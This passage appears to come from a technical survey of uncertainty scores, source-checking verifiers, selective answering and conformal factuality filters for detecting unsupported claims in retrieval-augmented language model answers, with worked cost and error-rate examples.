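Tiejin Chen, Longchao Da and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026). Unsupervised clustering groups items by similarity, without labels that define the groups. Semantic entropy does this explicitly when it groups answers by meaning. EigV does it less directly, by estimating how many different meanings the samples contain. For ten samples, EigV is 1 if they all mean the same thing and 10 if they have nothing in common. Neither measure shows whether any group contains the right answer, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake gets a low uncertainty score.

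Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), on the grounds that answers with high and low scores occupy different regions of the model's hidden states. This extension is less convincing, because almost any judgement a model makes will leave some trace in its hidden states. They also exempt token entropy, perplexity, groups of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels from the argument, so the subtitle is broader than their argument.

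The paper's main new evidence is that the methods disagree. For Qwen2.5 32B on a set of science questions, it lists the 10 percent of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The number of questions on both lists, divided by the number on either list, was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), and 0.13 for semantic entropy and EigV. Two random lists would give about 0.05. The methods clearly measure different things, but each could still be finding real errors that the others miss.

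They also object that the scores depend on settings such as the sampling temperature. When the temperature is near zero, all the samples are the same, so a method that compares them can do no better than chance. They want researchers to report results over a range of settings, and to measure how many errors a method catches while flagging fewer than 0.1 percent of correct answers.

Defenders reply that consistency is an imperfect proxy for correctness but still helps identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the 200 most uncertain answers include 60 of the errors. Checking those 200 would find three times as many errors as checking 200 at random, and 5 percent of the other 800 answers would be wrong, compared with 10 percent of the full set. Chen and colleagues answer that the 40 remaining errors are the most dangerous, because they look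 reliable.

Both points are correct, and which one matters more depends on what happens to the unchecked answers. The defenders also assume that the ranking works on the task at hand. The results for P(True) and Deg show that whether a ranking works can change from one model to the next, so a user needs some labelled answers from the same model and task to check it. For faithfulness, those labels have to record whether the source supports each answer.

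## When is uncertainty worth using instead of checking the source?

Recent prices weaken the main argument for uncertainty methods, which is that a direct check costs more because it needs the source and a second model to read it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two models on judging whether a supplied text supports each of 495 claims that people had already labelled. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, cost $0.05. At those prices, checking an answer with twenty claims costs about 18 cents with Astra and a tenth of a cent with Jev.

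| Approach | What it needs for each answer | Labels for training | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by a large model | source, second model | no | $8.93 per 1,000 claims |
| Check by a small verifier | source, second model | from its maker | $0.05 per 1,000 claims |
| Token entropy | token probabilities | no | 0.5–3% more time |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | token probabilities, entailment model | no | 3–163% more time |
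| Semantic entropy | extra samples, entailment model | no | 5–10 times the cost of one answer |
| Comparison with and without the source | source, probabilities for a finished text | no | one extra run over the answer |
| Attention score (RAUQ) | token probabilities, attention weights | no | 0.3% more time |
| Probe | hidden states | yes | very little once trained |

The semantic entropy figure comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), and the percentages come from experiments in earlier sections. Developers also need some labelled answers to set a threshold, whichever approach they choose.

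Sampling is hard to justify when the source is at hand. It requires generating several more answers to see whether the model repeats itself, while a small verifier can check the claim directly against the source. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models matched or beat language models that rated their confidence in each claim. They report that the entailment models used over 100 times less computation, but their estimates for equal amounts of text give a factor of 29 for gpt-oss-20b. The difference may arise because the language model's rating averages five responses.

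Token entropy and attention scores take less compute than almost any check, but not everyone can get them. Astra's interface, for example, does not return token probabilities.

### How many warnings are right?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A detector catches 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, so it raises 30 + 95 = 125 flags. Only 24 percent of the flags are right, and 20 unsupported claims get through. If b is the share of claims that are unsupported, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

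share of flags that are right = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

A stricter threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent and the detection rate to 20 percent. The detector would then flag about 20 claims, half of them correctly, but miss 40 of the 50 unsupported claims.

The 60 percent in this example is also optimistic. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.86 to catch 60 percent of unsupported claims at a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Mean token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.63 on RAGTruth's questions. A detector with that AUROC would catch about 21 percent at the same false-alarm rate, and one in ten flagged claims would actually be unsupported.

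Direct checks have the same difficulty. Do Rosario and Atef's counts imply that Astra caught 86 percent of the unsupported claims but also rejected 27 percent of the supported ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, Astra would flag about 296 claims, about 43 of them correctly. Jev would flag about 211, about 38 of them correctly. Both might do better on ordinary claims than on this benchmark.

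Better evidence helps more than a stricter threshold. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that check for invented references by searching for them in three places. Flagging every reference missing from at least one of the three catches 84 percent of the invented ones, with a false-alarm rate of 73 percent. Flagging only those missing from all three lowers the false-alarm rate to 5 percent but catches only 25 percent. A tool that also checks for contradictions between the reference and the records catches 82 percent at the same 5 percent false-alarm rate.

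### Declining to answer

In selective answering, a system answers only when its risk score is at or below a threshold. To aim for an error rate of 5 percent, developers test it on questions with known answers and choose the highest threshold at which no more than 5 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. It compared entropy scores with a correctness probe, which uses the model's hidden states for the question to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA.

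| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The better signal depends on the model. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk.

A system with a good AUROC may still be unable to meet a strict error target. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 50 of those are wrong. The other 500 include 250 errors, all with higher entropy than the 250 right answers among them. AUROC is 0.89, but the lowest error rate any threshold can reach is 6.7 percent, by accepting 750 answers with 50 errors. The system can meet a 5 percent target only by declining everything. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit for Ministral on the biomedical questions, where the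 entropy methods could not bring its error rate to 15 percent or less without declining nearly all the questions.

Combining entropy with the probe lowered that floor and improved most results across models and datasets. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set. The probe needs labelled answers, and the labels in these experiments recorded whether each answer was true. A system that should decline when its source lacks the answer would need a probe trained on labels that record whether the source supports each answer. The experiments also cover only short answers from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

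Selective answering can work well on some tasks. Liu reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 84.4 to 93.2 percent when it answered only the half of the questions with the lowest token entropy. On TruthfulQA, token entropy barely beat chance.

#### Telling the model how relevant its passages are

*I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) describes CERTA, a system that leaves the decision to the model. CERTA uses embeddings to measure how similar the question, the passage and the answer are to one another, puts the scores in the prompt and asks the model to be honest about its certainty. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage.

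Across 180 runs per version, the models answered "I don't know" 106 times with ordinary RAG and 124 times when the prompt added only a request for honesty. Adding the similarity between question and passage raised the count to 149, and using all three similarities gave 142. (The paper states 240 runs per version, but its total of 720 for four versions implies 180.) Di Scala and colleagues conclude that the request alone is sufficient and that the question-passage similarity makes the system more careful.

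This is weak evidence about faithfulness because only six of the 30 questions are factual, while the others ask about preferences, opinions and morals. More caution also isn't always better. With relevant passages, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 questions under ordinary RAG and to 12 with the question-passage score. Some of those passages say that no agreed answer exists, so part of the drop is appropriate. Similarity also measures topic more than support. For example, "Google was founded in 1998" is very similar to a passage that gives the founding year as 2001.

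### Conformal factuality

Selective answering withholds whole answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove individual claims until the rest of the answer is probably correct:

1. A model splits each answer into claims and scores them. The most useful score counted how many of five further answers contained the claim.
2. People label the claims in n calibration answers as right or wrong.
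3. For each calibration answer, the method records the highest score of any wrong claim. A cut-off above that score would have removed every error.
4. It sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th as the cut-off, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of answers that may still contain an error.
5. It drops every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the cut-off, and merges the others into a new text.

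Suppose there are nine calibration answers and α is 0.2, so k is 8. If the highest scores of a wrong claim in each answer are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the cut-off is the eighth smallest, 0.6. In the summary of the chemical plant explosion, the filter would keep "the explosion injured six people", which scores 0.9, and drop "paraxylene is carcinogenic", which scores 0.5.

The guarantee is:

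P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. It also assumes that the labels are right and that merging adds no claims. The probability is an average over questions and calibration sets, so a system with a target of 80 percent may do much worse on one kind of question. With calibration sets of 25 answers, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

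What counts as "correct" depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, so their experiments concern truth. The same proof would guarantee faithfulness if the labels recorded whether the source supports each claim. Because an empty answer counts as correct, the guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the filter then has to remove nearly everything.

The loss was moderate in the original tests. Removing about half the claims raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from roughly a quarter to 80 percent. The biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, for example, lost his date of birth and award nominations but kept his newspaper career.

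#### Filtering answers from retrieved passages

Later versions score each claim against the passages. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a formula from a 2025 method called Conformal-RAG:

score(c) = largest value of sim(x, d) · sim(c, d) over all passages d

Here sim is the similarity between the embeddings of two texts, x is the question and c is the claim. The score is a rough check of the source and doesn't use the model's uncertainty. A language model labelled the claims using both the passages and a reference answer, so the labels mix whether the passages support a claim with whether it is true.

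The table shows what happened to GPT-4o-mini's answers on Natural Questions.

| Target | Answers with any claim left | Share of those with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% |

At the strictest target, the filter counted as successful 96 percent of the time, mostly because it returned nothing. The answers it did return were hardly more reliable than those at the 80 percent target. This is partly because the calibration set was small. With 30 calibration answers and a 95 percent target, k is 30, so the single highest-scoring unsupported claim sets the cut-off for all answers.

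Results were better in a second study, where a model decided when to search again. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that a 95 percent target raised the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions that were fully supported from 65 to 89 percent among those that kept any claims, but only 17 percent of answers kept any. Across both models and three question sets, each with only 60 questions, that share ranged from 17 to 60 percent.

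Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A company that changes its model or the kind of document it works with therefore needs new labels before it can rely on the guarantee.

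### Showing uncertainty to readers

Leaving the decision to readers avoids deleting anything, but they don't always check when warned. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. Some saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw one score for the answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words shaded red.

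Shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Scores for each step did not raise agreement, but participants clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56, and searched the web on 25 percent, down from 34. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups, with no significant difference, so the experiment gives no sign that marking uncertainty helps people find errors. The shading came from token probabilities and the other scores from the model's own estimates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the method.

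*SpanUQ* (2026) warns of a related risk, that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. That text would include any claim the model repeats confidently in every sample.

A ranked list of things to check may work better than colours. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reading tool that groups doubtful passages, ranks them by importance and suggests what to do about each. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name by Braun and colleagues.) Eighteen people, who could do only a limited amount of checking, used both the tool and a display of confidence cues. They checked more efficiently with the tool and reported a lower workload.

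### Letting a cheap score choose what to check

A cascade applies a test that takes little compute to every case, and a more compute-intensive one only to the cases that remain doubtful. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) first tests whether a model's sampled answers agree. The system passes cases with clear agreement, fails those with clear disagreement, and for the rest samples answers from a second model and compares them. *HALLMARK* describes a cascade for references whose first stage settled 882 of 1,119 entries, leaving 237 for a language model with search tools. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) adds the sensible rule that a claim the system cannot settle must never count as supported.

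Do Rosario and Atef tested a cascade on claims labeled as supported or unsupported. It kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and sent the other claims, roughly a third, to Astra. The cascade reached 74.1 percent balanced accuracy at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, compared with 73.8 percent at $8.93 for Astra alone. However, it accepted 19 percent of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14 percent for Astra alone.

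Sending claims to Astra at random worked just as well as sending the same share chosen by Jev's confidence. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72. A cascade relies on that confidence to choose which claims to pass on. Anyone who builds one should compare it with random selection, because the saving may come simply from using the expensive model less.

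An uncertainty score could fill the same role. Suppose Astra checks only the claims flagged by the detector from the earlier example, which flags 125 of every 1,000. The cost falls from $8.93 to $1.12. If the detector and Astra make independent errors, together they find about 26 of the 50 unsupported claims, compared with 43 when Astra checks every claim. They also wrongly reject about 25 supported claims instead of 253, so about half of their final warnings are right.

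The saving is $7.81 for 17 more missed claims, or about 45 cents per missed claim. That may be reasonable if a person must review every warning and has time for only 50. It is not worthwhile for a summary of a patient's records, where one missed claim can cost far more than 45 cents.
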